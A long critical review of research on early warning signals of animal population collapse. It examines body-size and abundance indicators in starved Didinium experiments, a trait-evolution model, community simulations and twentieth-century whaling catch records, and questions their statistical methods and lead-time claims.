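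The second-ranked index uses no abundance statistics, but it ranked above every index built only from counts. The best of those, the coefficient of variation alone, came seventh. Mean size alone came sixteenth. The top index did combine counts with size, but the experiment gives much stronger support for measuring size than for adding counts to it. One more detected collapse changes the pooled true-positive rate by 0.06, and one more false alarm changes the false-positive rate by 0.1, so a single tube could have reversed the order of the top two indices.

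Adding more indicators did not generally help. The theory of combined signals predicts this when many of the indicators are near-duplicates or noise, and a tally of the top 20 at 2σ is consistent with that prediction.

| Indicators in the index | Possible indices | Number in the top 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 2 | 21 | 5 | 24% |
| 3 | 35 | 5 | 14% |
| 4 | 35 | 6 | 17% |
| 5 | 21 | 1 | 5% |
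| 6 or 7 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Clements and Ozgul write that the composite approach performs "significantly better than single leading indicators alone", although their methods section describes no statistical test between indices. The very best indices were composites, but a single indicator was more likely to reach the top 20 than a randomly chosen composite.

Return rate explains some of this pattern. It appears in 16 of the 20 best indices at 1σ and in none of the 20 best at 2σ, and an index with six or seven ingredients almost has to include it. In the medium group, return rate alone was the best index at 1σ. Because its usefulness depends so heavily on the threshold, return rate is a poor candidate for general use. This dependence is also a sign of how much the whole ranking depends on the analyst's choices.

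Clements and Ozgul call the result preliminary because these tubes do not necessarily represent other population crashes, and they recommend their best index only for series of about the same length. The benefit of including a trait depends on how strongly it responds to the pressure on the population. Width changed a great deal in these tubes because the pressure was hunger. Clements and Ozgul would include a trait only if theory gave a reason to expect it to respond to the particular stress, and they ask for tests of which indices still work on noisy data from real wildlife surveys.

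### How early the warnings came

The paper gives three lead times. At 1σ, warnings appeared up to 16 days before a bifurcation. At 2σ, including size made true warnings detectable 11 days before. The conclusion gives "up to 10 days" for reliable detection. All three figures are from the early end of the range, and warnings for a typical population would have come later. The endpoint is slightly ambiguous, because the lead times in the text are measured from the bifurcation, but the axis of the timing graph is labelled "Days before extinction". The text is probably right, as the analysed series stop at the bifurcation.

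The food started to fall on day 18, and starvation could not have caused a warning before then. A 16-day warning is therefore possible only if the population's bifurcation fell on day 34 or later, and an 11-day warning only if it fell on day 29 or later. The next table shows when the warnings would have come if each bifurcation had fallen on the day the food ran out. The figures in brackets are the daily rations at the time.

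| Group | Assumed bifurcation | Warning 16 days before | Warning 11 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | day 38 | day 22 (240 prey) | day 27 (165 prey) |
| Medium | day 33 | day 17 (300 prey) | day 22 (220 prey) |
| Fast | day 28 | day 12 (300 prey) | day 17 (300 prey) |

On these assumptions, a 16-day warning would be a response to hunger only in the slow group. In the other two groups, it would have come while every tube was still getting its full ration, so it would have been a false alarm that happened to precede a collapse. The scoring rule would still count it as a true positive, because any alarm in the 20 days before a bifurcation counts as one. The timing results pool the three groups, so they do not show which populations gave the earliest warnings.

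The 16-day figure is also doubtful because the earliest warnings came so near the start of the series. An alarm that compares an index with its own running mean cannot reach a 1σ threshold before the third observation, and 16 days before the end of a 20-day series falls at about the fourth. These warnings therefore relied on a mean and standard deviation calculated from four values, and more than half of the healthy controls also crossed the threshold. Random scatter explains them at least as well as starvation does. Clements and Ozgul report that including size tended to make false warnings earlier as well as true ones.

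The 11-day figure is more credible. It falls around the ninth observation, whereas a 2σ alarm becomes possible at the sixth, and only about one control in ten gave a false alarm. Whether the warning came after the food began to fall depends on the bifurcation dates, and two statements in the methods are hard to reconcile on this point. If every series contains 20 daily observations, none earlier than day 12, no bifurcation can have come before about day 32, and an 11-day warning would fall on day 21 or later, after the first cut in rations. But the fast group ran out of food on day 28. Either its populations held their numbers for several days without new prey, or some of their series were shorter than 20 days and some of the warnings may have come too early to be real.

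Even a genuine 11-day warning came after day 19, when the experimenters could already tell from the food supply that the *Didinium* were in trouble. The method is meant for cases where nobody can measure the stress directly.

### Days and generations

Clements and Ozgul equate ten days with about 20 generations, which implies that a cell divides every half-day. However, Arkilanian and colleagues, working with the same data, use a generation time of roughly two days, which would make ten days only five generations. In their introduction, they describe the daily samples as coming about once every two generations, which matches the half-day figure, but in their analysis they treat one day as half a generation.

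Arkilanian and colleagues cite a paper almost a century older than their own for the two-day figure, Beers (1926), *The life‐cycle in the ciliate Didinium nasutum with reference to encystment*. Beers kept three groups of *Didinium* lines on a surplus of *Paramecium*, the longest for 786 generations, and their rate of division did not drop. Those 786 generations would have taken more than four years at two days each, or about 13 months at half a day each. The shorter period seems more likely because somebody had to feed and divide the cultures by hand, but this is only indirect evidence.

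Population growth in the 2016 tubes provides a rough check on the generation time. About three cells on day 0 had become about 50 by the time sampling began after day 6, which is about four doublings in six days. Some cells probably died, and growth must have slowed as the tubes filled up, so the average time between divisions was at most a day and a half and perhaps much less. Two days is therefore too long for well-fed *Didinium* in these conditions. At the rate of those first days, ten days would be at least six or seven generations and could be as many as 20.

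However, the cells were running out of food when the warnings appeared, and presumably divided more slowly than the founders had. There could then be well under 20 generations between a warning and a collapse, and perhaps close to five after all. For an animal with a generation time of ten years, five generations would mean a lead time of 50 years instead of 200. It is safer to give the lead time in days until someone measures how often a starving *Didinium* divides.

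## The same data again: unequal weights and fewer samples

The best index from 2016 gave equal weight to the coefficient of variation, mean size and the standard deviation of size. Equal weighting is only a default, and a manager who can count few of the animals but measures them well might give the measurements more weight. Clements, van de Pol and Ozgul (2018) reanalysed the data on starved *Didinium* in a preprint, *Weighted trait-abundance early warning signals better predict population collapse*, to test whether unequal weights would improve the index.

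### A thousand weightings

They multiplied each standardized indicator by a whole number from 1 to 10 before adding the three, and tried every combination with a 2σ threshold. That makes 1,000 weightings, of which 841 are distinct, since 2:2:2 gives the same warnings as 1:1:1. They then calculated each weighting's net score in the slow, medium and fast groups.

The best overall weighting had to score well in all three groups, with little variation between them. It was 4:7:4 for the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of size and mean size, but it was only slightly better than equal weights overall. It matched the best weighting in the fast group, was average in the medium group and did worse than equal weights in the slow group.

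The highest score for any weighting in any group was 0.8, in the slow group. The best equally weighted indices had scored about 0.7 in that group in 2016, and a difference of 0.1 corresponds to one false alarm among ten controls.

Clements and colleagues attribute the differences between groups to the rate of forcing. Mean size fell rapidly in the fast group and more gradually in the medium group, where giving more weight to the coefficient of variation improved the predictions. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the slow group. The spread of sizes had grown most there, yet 4:7:4, which puts almost half of the weight on the spread, did worse than equal weights. Even if the explanation is right, a manager would need to know how fast conditions were worsening before choosing the weights.

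There is a simple reason to expect small gains. If the indicators have independent errors, signals of strength δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, and weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, then

signal-to-noise ratio = (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + w₃δ₃)/√(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

The ratio is highest when the weights are proportional to the indicators' strengths. Suppose the true strengths were 4, 7 and 4. Ideal weights would give a ratio of 9, and equal weights 15/√3 = 8.66, which is 4% less. If equal weights detected 59% of collapses at a false-positive rate of 10%, ideal weights would detect 61%, or one more collapse in every 44. Weights matter more when one indicator is useless. If the third indicator had no signal and the other two were equally strong, changing the weights from 1:1:1 to 10:10:1 would raise the ratio by 22%.

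### One more population

The preprint's abstract nevertheless cites an improvement of more than 60%. This figure comes from the medium group, where the best weighting scored 62.5% higher than equal weights. The following calculation is not in the preprint. It assumes that the analysis used the same four medium-group collapses and ten controls as in 2016.

With i collapses detected and j false alarms, the net score is i/4 − j/10, which is always a multiple of 0.05. A 62.5% rise multiplies the score by 13/8, so the only possible scores are 0.40 before the rise and 0.65 after it. The next pair, 0.80 and 1.30, exceeds the maximum of 1. A score of 0.65 requires three detected collapses and one false alarm (0.75 − 0.10). A score of 0.40 requires either two detected collapses and one false alarm, or four detected collapses and six false alarms. Six false alarms are hard to believe, because in 2016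 the same threshold had produced about one false alarm.

The simplest reading is therefore that the new weights detected one more of the four populations. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 93% for two detections out of four, and 19% to 99% for three. The percentage increase is large partly because the starting score was low. One extra detection adds 0.25, which is 62.5% of a starting score of 0.40 but only 38% of 0.65.

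### Choosing weights by their results

The search included equal weights, so the best weighting could not score lower than equal weights, and any random variation between weightings would look like an improvement. If every weighting detected half of all collapses, a given weighting would still, by luck, detect at least three out of four collapses 31% of the time. If the 841 weightings amounted to only five independent attempts, at least one would do this well 85% of the time.

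Statisticians call this overfitting, and it can make an index worse as well as make it look better than it is. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points each and tuned the settings of a classification program for each. The error estimated from the 64 points fell throughout the tuning, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps. It then began to rise, as the tuning started to "exploit the meaningless statistical peculiarities of the sample".

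Clements and colleagues scored the weightings on the same populations they used to choose them. The three-part index had already performed best of 127 candidates in these tubes, so the reported gain comes after two rounds of selection on the same data. Cawley and Talbot recommend repeating the whole process of choosing settings for every new sample, and measuring performance on data that played no part in the choice. With the *Didinium* data, one could choose the weights using two of the starved groups and test them on the third, holding back some of the controls as well. This would also mimic the situation of a manager who doesn't know the rate of forcing.

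Economists have often had similar results. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that a simple average of forecasts often beats more sophisticated weighting schemes. One explanation is that the gain from ideal weights is often too small to make up for the errors in estimating them. That seems to apply here, where the potential gain is 4% and there are 16 collapses from which to estimate the weights.

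Clements and colleagues also suggest basing the weights on something other than the results, such as expert opinion, the share of a habitat that a survey covers, or simulated fish communities. Fixing the weights in one of these ways before looking at the collapses would avoid the overfitting. But the 2018 analysis did not test any of them. It varied the weights and left the quality of the data unchanged, so it doesn't show that giving less weight to poorer data improves warnings.

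### Shorter and thinner records

Arkilanian and colleagues asked how long a record must be, and how often the population must be counted, for a warning to be possible. They simulated the two harvest models described earlier, one with a smooth decline to extinction and one with an abrupt collapse, and raised the harvest rate at three speeds. They thinned the simulated records to one count every 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 generations. Separately, they shortened the records by deleting the earliest counts one at a time until six were left.

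They used two count-based indicators, the standard deviation and lag-1 autocorrelation, calculated in a moving window half as long as the record. To measure whether an indicator was rising, they used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of values in a series:

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall)/(n(n − 1)/2)

The series 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 has five rising pairs and one falling pair, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. τ is 1 for a steady rise and −1 for a steady fall. Arkilanian and colleagues counted a collapse as missed (a false negative) if τ was zero or less.

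In the simulations, count-based signals needed at least ten generations of data under fast forcing and about five under moderate forcing. The minimum under slow forcing was unclear. The populations in most danger therefore needed the longest records relative to the time available. For Atlantic bluefin tuna, ten generations take 22 to 35 years. The median record in the Living Planet Index, a database of more than 22,000 wildlife population series, covers six years, which is ten generations only for an animal that reproduces at about seven months old.

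The effect of thinning is harder to interpret. The table gives the percentage of simulated collapses that each indicator missed.

| Generations between counts | Standard deviation: slow, moderate, fast | Autocorrelation: slow, moderate, fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5, 51.4, 39.5 | 46.5, 46.4, 52.5 |
| 1 | 52.4, 50.4, 51.0 | 46.1, 47.8, 46.5 |
| 0.5 | 51.5, 44.5, 50.4 | 49.7, 48.0, 48.2 |
| 0.25 | 45.1, 41.7, 58.7 | 46.6, 42.6, 60.7 |

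The average rate of missed collapses is 49%. A series with no trend would give a τ of zero or less about half of the time, so these indicators did hardly better than chance at any resolution. A note to the figures defines the rate as missed collapses divided by detected ones, which would mean that 33% of all collapses were missed, but this conflicts with the paper's description of its method. Under either definition, thinning the data did little harm mainly because the indicators carried little signal to begin with.

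The fast-forcing results also cast doubt on the ten-generation minimum. Those records had nine counts when thinned to one every two generations, so they covered roughly 16 to 18 generations. Even with four counts per generation, both indicators had miss rates of about 60%. Ten generations may be necessary under fast forcing, but they are clearly not enough.

### Did body size halve the data needed?

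The preprint version, *Effect of time-series length and resolution* (2019), put the longest usable interval between counts at half a generation. It reported that adding body size halved both the length and the resolution required. The published paper keeps the claim about length but not the one about resolution, because it finds no evident loss of performance at lower resolution.

The claim that adding body size halves the required record length also has a problem. The minimum of five to ten generations comes from the simulations, which did not include body size. The results with body size come from the *Didinium* tubes. Most count-based signals failed in those tubes even with the longest records, so the tubes provide no minimum length for counts alone.

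In the tubes, the combined signals rose on average at nearly every record length tested, and they still worked when Arkilanian and colleagues used only every second day's sample. But mean size alone did just as well. Among the signals that included size, only the sum of size and autocorrelation failed. This happened in the slow group when the record was shorter than five generations, and it means that adding autocorrelation made the size signal worse there.

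Most of the experimental results appear only as graphs, but the preprint text reports that in the fast group, the standard deviation missed 90% of collapses after thinning. This is much worse than chance, so the standard deviation must usually have been falling. Small samples probably explain part of this, because the chance scatter in a daily count shrinks as the population dies out. The 2016 index avoided this problem by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. Without that division, counts look less informative than they are, which exaggerates the advantage of body size.

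The uncertainty about generation time matters here too. If a generation lasts half a day rather than two days, the five generations become 20, and the saving for a long-lived animal would be much smaller.

### Warnings without controls

Arkilanian and colleagues used only the three starved groups, not the controls, so they did not measure false positives. An indicator that rose in every tube, including the well-fed ones, would have scored perfectly in their analysis. Counting any positive τ as a warning is also very lenient, because about half of all stable populations would have one by chance.

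Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020) show in *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ* that τ can easily be large even when a population is stable, because neighbouring windows share most of their data and their values tend to drift together. In simulations of a harvested population under constant conditions, a τ value that was in the top 10% when each window covered 5% of the record was only in the top 40% when each window covered half of it. In simulations of populations that were approaching a transition, the values of τ were spread almost evenly around zero when there were 200 observations or fewer, as they would be for random data.

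A tube in the 2016 experiment supplied about 20 observations, so a ten-day window gives 11 values of an indicator. If these were independent, τ would have a standard deviation of 0.23, and values above about 0.38 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Because the windows overlap, the real 5% threshold is higher. Chen and colleagues recommend a significance test that allows for the overlap.

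Testing only populations that collapsed also risks the selection bias described earlier. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated 1,000 populations in constant conditions, 266 of which died out by chance. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole, even though no bifurcation was approaching. The *Didinium* died because their food ran out, so this bias is not the main concern here, but leaving out the controls still gives up much of the advantage of an experiment. The controls would be easy to test, since the 2016 dataset includes daily body sizes for the well-fed tubes.

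### One set of tubes

The 2016 experiment, the weighting study, the series-length study and part of the theoretical work by Baruah and colleagues all use the same tubes, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, examined this problem for significance tests. A researcher who runs 20 tests on a dataset is expected to correct for all 20. If 20 researchers each run one, usually nobody corrects, although the chance of a false positive is the same. With a 5% threshold and no real effects, four independent tests produce at least one false positive 19% of the time. Simulations with 100 tests almost always produced at least one false positive.

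One remedy Thompson and colleagues propose is to divide the threshold by the number of tests so far, which would give the fourth test on a dataset a threshold of 1.25%. This would be difficult to apply to the *Didinium* studies, which mostly rank indices instead of testing hypotheses. The first two studies alone compared 967 indices on at most 26 populations.

A stricter threshold also can't correct for features that all the tubes share. In every collapse, the same predator ran out of the same food, and the daily samples contained only a few cells. The simulations by Arkilanian and colleagues don't depend on the tubes, but their models leave out body size. All of the evidence for body size in the weighting and series-length studies therefore comes from the original experiment.

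## When body size changes before population size does

In 2018, Baruah and colleagues proposed a theory of why body size should change before population size, using a model in which a population's average trait and its numbers both respond to the same environmental change. Such a theory would help to predict where the signal might appear outside the *Didinium* experiments.

### A trait that follows a moving optimum

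The model tracks a closed population from one generation to the next. Each individual has a trait, such as body size, and the environment determines which value of the trait is best. Individuals far from this optimum leave fewer offspring, and crowding reduces everyone's reproduction. Two equations describe what happens:

N(t+1) = N(t) · R(t)

z(t+1) = a(t) + σ² · (slope of log mean fitness) + b · u(t)

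N is the number of individuals, and R is the average number each one leaves in the next generation. R depends on the net reproductive rate R₀, crowding, and how well the average trait suits the environment.

The second equation gives the average trait, z. Its inherited part is a, and σ² is the amount of heritable variation available to selection. The slope measures how much fitness would improve if the average trait moved slightly. The last term is plasticity, where u is a cue from the environment and b is how strongly individuals respond to it. Ground squirrels, for example, may use snow cover as a cue for when to leave hibernation. Responding to this cue helps them only while snow cover reliably indicates the food supply.

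Fitness falls on either side of the optimum in a bell-shaped curve, and w² measures the curve's width. If the average trait is a distance δ from the optimum, selection moves it by σ²δ/(w² + σ²) in one generation, and the mismatch multiplies the population's growth by exp(−δ²/(2(w² + σ²))).

### One generation of change

Baruah and colleagues set w² to 40 and σ² to 0.5, switched plasticity off, and started the average trait at its optimum of 2. They then compared a sudden jump of 1.5 units in the optimum with a shift of 0.2 or less. They measured both responses as proportions of the starting value. The table shows the calculations for these two cases and one in between.

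| Shift in the optimum | Fall in numbers | Change in average trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.12% |

After the large jump, population size falls three times as much as the trait changes, but after the small shift, the trait changes more than twice as much as population size. This is because the loss of fitness depends on the square of δ, while the response to selection depends on δ itself. A bell curve is nearly flat at the top, so a small mismatch reduces fitness very little, but selection still begins to move the trait.

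The losses from a large jump also build up. Selection closes only 1.2% of the gap between the trait and its new optimum each generation, so the trait needs about 56 generations to get halfway there. If crowding did not ease as numbers fell, the population would be 22% smaller after ten generations, while the trait would have changed by 9%.

In these calculations, the response to the small shift is far too small to detect in practical monitoring. The average trait moves by 0.0025 units, while individuals vary with a standard deviation of 0.71. An observer would have to measure about 330,000 individuals for the change to be twice its standard error.

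The other problem is that the break-even point depends on the trait's scale. The two proportional changes are equal when δ is about 2σ²/z₀, where z₀ is the trait's starting value. That is 0.5 here, but it would be 0.05 if the trait had started at 20 and nothing else had changed. Body size at least has a natural zero, but when cells shrink, their width falls by a smaller percentage than their volume. The same cells could therefore appear to change less than population size if measured by width, and more if measured by volume.

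### Gradual change

In the simulations, the optimum moved over many generations. Baruah and colleagues plotted the proportional change in the trait and the proportional fall in numbers over the first 20 generations, and calculated the area under each curve. They called the difference ∆shift:

∆shift = (area under the trait curve) − (area under the numbers curve)

A positive ∆shift is a sign that the trait shifted before the population declined, and a negative value is a sign that the population declined first. With R₀ = 1.2, b = 0.2 and σ² = 0.5, ∆shift was negative whenever the optimum moved 1.5 units in 15 generations or fewer. It became positive when the change was slower, if the cue was reliable.

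Fifteen generations of a long-lived animal can take more than a century, and many of the changes that threaten such animals happen much faster.

The area measure combines timing with magnitude, as the paper acknowledges, and this can hide which change came first. Suppose the optimum moves by 0.05 units per generation, or 1.5 units in 30 generations, with no plasticity or relief from crowding. For about the first 14 generations, the trait has fallen by a larger percentage than population size. By generation 20, population size has fallen by about 8% and the trait by about 6%, and the two areas are nearly equal. ∆shift is therefore close to zero, even though the trait led for most of the period.

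When the optimum changes slowly, it also moves less within a 20-generation window. In the model, it moves fastest at the start and then levels off. If it takes 60 generations to move 1.5 units, it moves only about 0.7 units in the first 20. Some of the advantage of slow change may therefore come from comparing populations at an earlier stage of their decline. The 15-generation threshold depends on the chosen window and parameters, so it shouldn't be applied directly to real species.

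Four other factors affected which response came first.

- **Predictability.** Baruah and colleagues compared a cue that followed the environment perfectly with one that never changed. With the constant cue, numbers fell first even in some cases where the optimum took more than 15 generations to move.
- **Plasticity.** When b was above 0.2, the trait could lead even under fast change, because individuals adjusted without waiting for selection. This also required a reliable cue.
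- **Genetic variation.** More variation speeds up evolution. Selection closes 0.12% of the gap per generation when σ² is 0.05 and 1.5% when it is 0.6. This helped the trait to lead only when change was slow. In versions of the model where selection used up the variation, the trait's lead was smaller.
- **Reproduction.** A higher R₀ helped mainly by keeping numbers up for longer. Under fast change, populations with an R₀ below 1.2 declined before their trait visibly shifted.

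Baruah and colleagues expect traits such as body size to be most useful as warnings in species with fast life histories, in environments that change slowly and predictably. This is bad news for conservation, because slow-breeding species often need the most warning.

They also compared the trait with two count-based signals, standard deviation and autocorrelation. They used one version of the model with a smooth transcritical bifurcation and another with an abrupt fold. In both, the trait could shift well before the count-based signals did, especially when change was slow or moderate. In *Eco-evolutionary processes underlying early warning signals of population declines*, Baruah, Clements and Ozgul (2019) later found that reproduction, genetic variation and plasticity affect the strength of both count-based and trait-based signals. Combining the two kinds of signal predicted declines better.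 Low genetic variation or slow reproduction can therefore change how much each part of a composite index contributes, so a weighting that works for one species may not suit another.

### What happened in the starved tubes

Baruah and colleagues then calculated ∆shift for the starved *Didinium* populations. Because ∆shift doesn't require a date for the bifurcation, they could use 25 populations, up from 16 in the original analysis. They had seven populations in the slow group, although Clements and Ozgul had reported eight.

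The table compares their results with the number of generations over which the food ran out. The generation time of *Didinium* in these tubes is uncertain, so the table gives three possibilities.

| Group | Food fell to zero over | Generations, at half a day each | At one day each | At two days each | Size shifted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 days | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Medium | 15 days | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 7 of 9 |
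| Slow | 20 days | 40 | 20 | 10 | 4 of 7 |

The contrast between the fast and medium groups fits the theory, though a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if speed had no effect. The slow group fits less well. The model predicts that size should lead at least as clearly there as in the medium group, but it led in only four of seven tubes, which is close to the half expected by chance. Baruah and colleagues suggest that cells in the slow group shrank only slightly before numbers fell, so the area for size was too small to exceed the area for numbers. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The paper's statement that the data prove the simulations "qualitatively" correct is too strong for 25 tubes with mixed results.

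The 15-generation threshold separates the fast group from the other two only if a generation lasted between 16 and 24 hours. At half a day, the figure Clements and Ozgul used, even the fast group had 20 generations to respond, and body size should have changed before numbers did in all three groups. At two days, numbers should have fallen first in all three. A generation time of just under a day is plausible, but the comparison is still loose because a loss of 300 prey a day can't be converted into units of the model's optimum.

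The area measure may also have biased the comparison against body size in the fast group, which reached the final crash soonest. Numbers in a dying population fall by 100%, while cell width falls by much less, so a window that includes more of the crash is more likely to give a negative ∆shift.

Numbers usually fell before size in the fast group, which seems to conflict with the 2016 finding that indices including size gave warnings there. One possible explanation is that ∆shift compares proportional changes, whereas a warning depends on how large a change is relative to the indicator's usual variation. A count of five cells has a chance error of more than 40%, but if the cells' widths vary by 10%, their average width has an error of only 4.5%. A 10% fall in width could then be detectable while a 30% fall in numbers was not, so body size could give the earlier warning even when numbers had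 changed more.

### Adapting or starving

The model and the experiment involve different kinds of trait change. In the model, the environment changes which trait value is best, and the population does better by moving towards that value. In the experiment, the environmental change was the removal of food.

The genetic half of the model matters little here because the experimental population was clonal, and Baruah and colleagues attribute the shrinking mostly to plasticity. With σ² near zero, selection cannot change the trait, and only the term b·u remains. The model's remaining contribution is the idea that plastic shrinking keeps a population going. Baruah and colleagues argue that this happened in the medium group, where cells shrank in step with the food supply and the population kept growing until the cells could shrink no further.

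Smaller cells may cope better with hunger because they need less food, so shrinking could delay a population's decline. DeLong and colleagues had earlier found that *Didinium* adjusts its size to match its food demand to the supply, which supports this view. But Clements and Ozgul had expected smaller individuals to reproduce less, in which case shrinking would bring the decline closer.

Both accounts predict that body size changes before population size, so the order of events cannot distinguish them, but comparing tubes on the same ration could. Populations whose cells shrink most should last longer if shrinking is adaptive and die out sooner if it is damage from hunger. The populations compared should have similar numbers of predators, since crowding leaves less food for each cell.

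Food per cell suggests a simpler explanation that doesn't require an optimum. Fifty *Didinium* sharing 300 *Paramecium* a day get six each. If the daily supply halves before any predators die, they get three each and presumably shrink. If the number of predators has also halved, the survivors get six each again, so food shortage wouldn't make them smaller. When food declines slowly, predator numbers have time to adjust, so cells should shrink less. This fits the small shifts in the slow group and the 2016 finding that average width fell fastest where food declined fastest. It doesn't explain why numbers appeared to fall first in most of the fast tubes, unless the area measure is partly responsible.

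The model also leaves out the collapse itself. In its main simulations, the optimum starts at 2 and moves towards zero, so the average trait can be at most about 2 units away from it. A gap of that size reduces mean fitness by about 5%. This is too little to prevent recovery, because even at the lowest reproductive rate tested, an uncrowded population would otherwise grow by 10% per generation. In one published example, fast change cut numbers by about half, but these populations could not die out. Baruah and colleagues say they are modelling the initial decline, before evolution has had time to rescue a population. In the tubes, the predators had no new optimum to adapt to, because no body size allows a predator to live without prey.

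The model is therefore most useful here as an argument that the rate of change matters in the *Didinium* experiment. A separate experiment gives that idea some support. Cerini and colleagues saw changes in an orderly sequence when copper built up gradually, but not when they added predators all at once. The model does not establish why the starving cells shrank, or that their shrinking measured how close the population was to extinction.

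### A warming experiment

In *Effect of habitat quality and phenotypic variation*, the same three researchers (Clements, Baruah and Ozgul, 2021) tested body size as a warning signal in another ciliate, under another kind of stress. They used three populations of *Askenasia volvox* that differed in their traits, and kept them in habitats of two levels of quality with no warming, slow warming or fast warming, 18 combinations in all. Habitat quality and warming affected how stable the populations were and how well count-based signals worked much more than trait diversity did. Trait-based signals were more reliable than count-based ones and generally worked well whatever the conditions.

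This experiment supports body size as a warning signal more strongly than another analysis of the 2016 tubes would, because the species, the stress and the data are all new. It also complicates the theory a little, because more variation between individuals should help a trait respond, but the diversity of the populations made relatively little difference. The theory and the experiment deal with different kinds of variation, however. The model's σ² is heritable variation within one population, while the experiment compared populations with different visible traits.

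With warming, as with starvation, it is unclear whether body size tracks the danger of collapse or only the stress. Clements and Ozgul noted in 2016 that body size often falls in response to a changing climate, so cells in a warmer dish might shrink even in a population that would survive.

### Where trait signals failed

Trait signals were poor warnings of collapse in the simulations in *Community structure determines the predictability of population collapse* (Baruah, Ozgul and Clements, 2022). The simulations used two types of community, each with six species. In one, species benefited each other, as plants and pollinators do. The other was a food web with three species at the bottom, two consumers and a top predator. How strongly two species interacted depended on how well their traits matched, and the traits could evolve.

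The researchers harvested one species at a time until it collapsed, with 100 runs for each species and 600 for each type of community. They followed its average trait, standard deviation and autocorrelation from the start of the harvest until its numbers had fallen by 45%, and used Kendall's tau to check whether each signal was rising. They accepted a trait shift in either direction, reversing the sign of any downward shift, which should have made a trait signal easier to find.

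Even so, body size was an unreliable predictor in both types of community, and often hardly changed while numbers fell steeply. Standard deviation and autocorrelation did better overall, but their success depended on the species. They worked best for the two species with the most partners in the mutualistic community, and for the three at the bottom of the food web. Predators could collapse with little warning from either kind of signal. The total abundance of all six species also gave fairly reliable warnings of some collapses, but not those of predators.

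The researchers suspect the reason is how traits affected the populations in their model, and the equations support this. Selection acts on a trait only if the trait changes an individual's growth rate. The harvest depended on the number of individuals, not their traits, so it exerted no direct selection. A trait could respond only indirectly, if the harvest changed how the species interacted with others. In the 2018 model, by contrast, the environmental change acted on the trait by design.

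The comparison is limited because the simulations included no unharvested populations, so they give no false-positive rates, and because the count-based signals were tested on data that ran until numbers had fallen by almost half. Neither limit explains the trait signal's poor performance, since it was tested over the same period and by a more lenient standard. The result supports Clements and Ozgul's advice to use only traits that should, in theory, respond to the particular stress. If a harvest took large and small individuals alike, average size could stay the same until the population collapsed, unless the survivors' food supply or the population's mix of ages also changed.

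## Whaling records: shrinking catches before stocks collapsed

In the six-species simulations, the harvest took individuals of any size, but whalers preferred large animals, so hunting could directly reduce the whales' average size. Clements, Blanchard and colleagues (2017), in *Body size shifts and early warning signals precede the historic collapse*, applied the combined index to twentieth-century catches of blue, fin, sei and sperm whales, in the first test of the method on wild populations.

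### Catches of four species

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), set up under a 1946 treaty to regulate whaling, required whalers to record the size and approximate location of every whale they killed. According to *Shrinking whales and what we can learn from the past*, the lead author's account of the study, the records cover more than 2.8 million whales from 1900 onwards. Whalers killed over 30,000 blue whales in the peak year.

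Clements and colleagues found that the mean length of caught whales fell by up to four metres over 70 years. The largest fall seems to have been in sperm whales. According to the University of Zurich's *Lessons from whale population collapse could help future species at risk*, sperm whales caught in the 1980s were four metres shorter on average than those caught in 1905. The University of Tasmania's *This one factor is eerily good at predicting whale population collapse* (2017) reports declines of two to three metres in fin and sei whales and about five metres in blue whales, which is more than the maximum Clements and colleagues found.

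Warnings appeared up to 40 years before the collapse. According to *Whales shrank before populations crashed* (Hood, 2017), a news agency report that quotes the study, blue, fin and sei whales began shrinking a couple of decades ahead, and only sperm whales began at least 40 years ahead. Clements and colleagues also concluded that combining catches with body lengths shortened the record needed and reduced the risk of false alarms. The rule that an alarm counts only if it repeats the following year, which they later tried on simulated cod, also comes from this study.

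A 40-year warning spans few sperm whale generations. *Science at Risk* (2025), a plea for funding long-term research, cites the whale study as a good example and equates 40 years with about four generations. But Whitehead and Shin (2022), in *Current global population size, post-whaling trend and historical trajectory of sperm whales*, treat the 82 years from 1940 to 2022 as three generations, or about 27 years each. By that estimate, 40 years is about one and a half generations, whereas the 11-day warning in the *Didinium* tubes was at least five.

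### Fewer catches or fewer whales

In Hood's account, the collapse is the point at which annual catches dropped sharply. Catches depend on more than the number of whales:

C = q·E·N

The size of a catch depends on the number of whales, the hunting effort and the share of the whales that one unit of effort catches. A smaller catch is evidence of fewer whales only if neither the effort nor that share has also fallen.

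The inference is sound for blue whales. *WhaleVis* (2023), a tool for mapping the International Whaling Commission's records, shows that catches declined in the 1960s even though whalers were searching harder. Whalers then moved on to fin, sei and finally minke whales.

Sperm whales are a more doubtful case. Whitehead and Shin combined surveys with a population model and estimated that the species numbered about 1.95 million in 1711 and 845,000 in 2022. They estimated a 48% decline since 1940, after a slight recovery at the end of the period. Catches fell from more than 18,000 in a single year in the North Pacific alone to an average of 12 a year worldwide after the IWC's ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. The catch therefore fell by over 99.9% while the population roughly halved, and much of the fall in catches was due to the end of the whaling industry.

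Some of the counts hardly reflect the number of whales. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015), in *What's the catch?*, list the sperm whales that Japanese factory fleets reported from the North Pacific. The totals are exactly 3,000 in 1966, 1968 and 1969, and 1,803 in 1973 and 1974. These totals look like quotas. The coefficient of variation of such a series would be zero for years and then jump when the quota changed.

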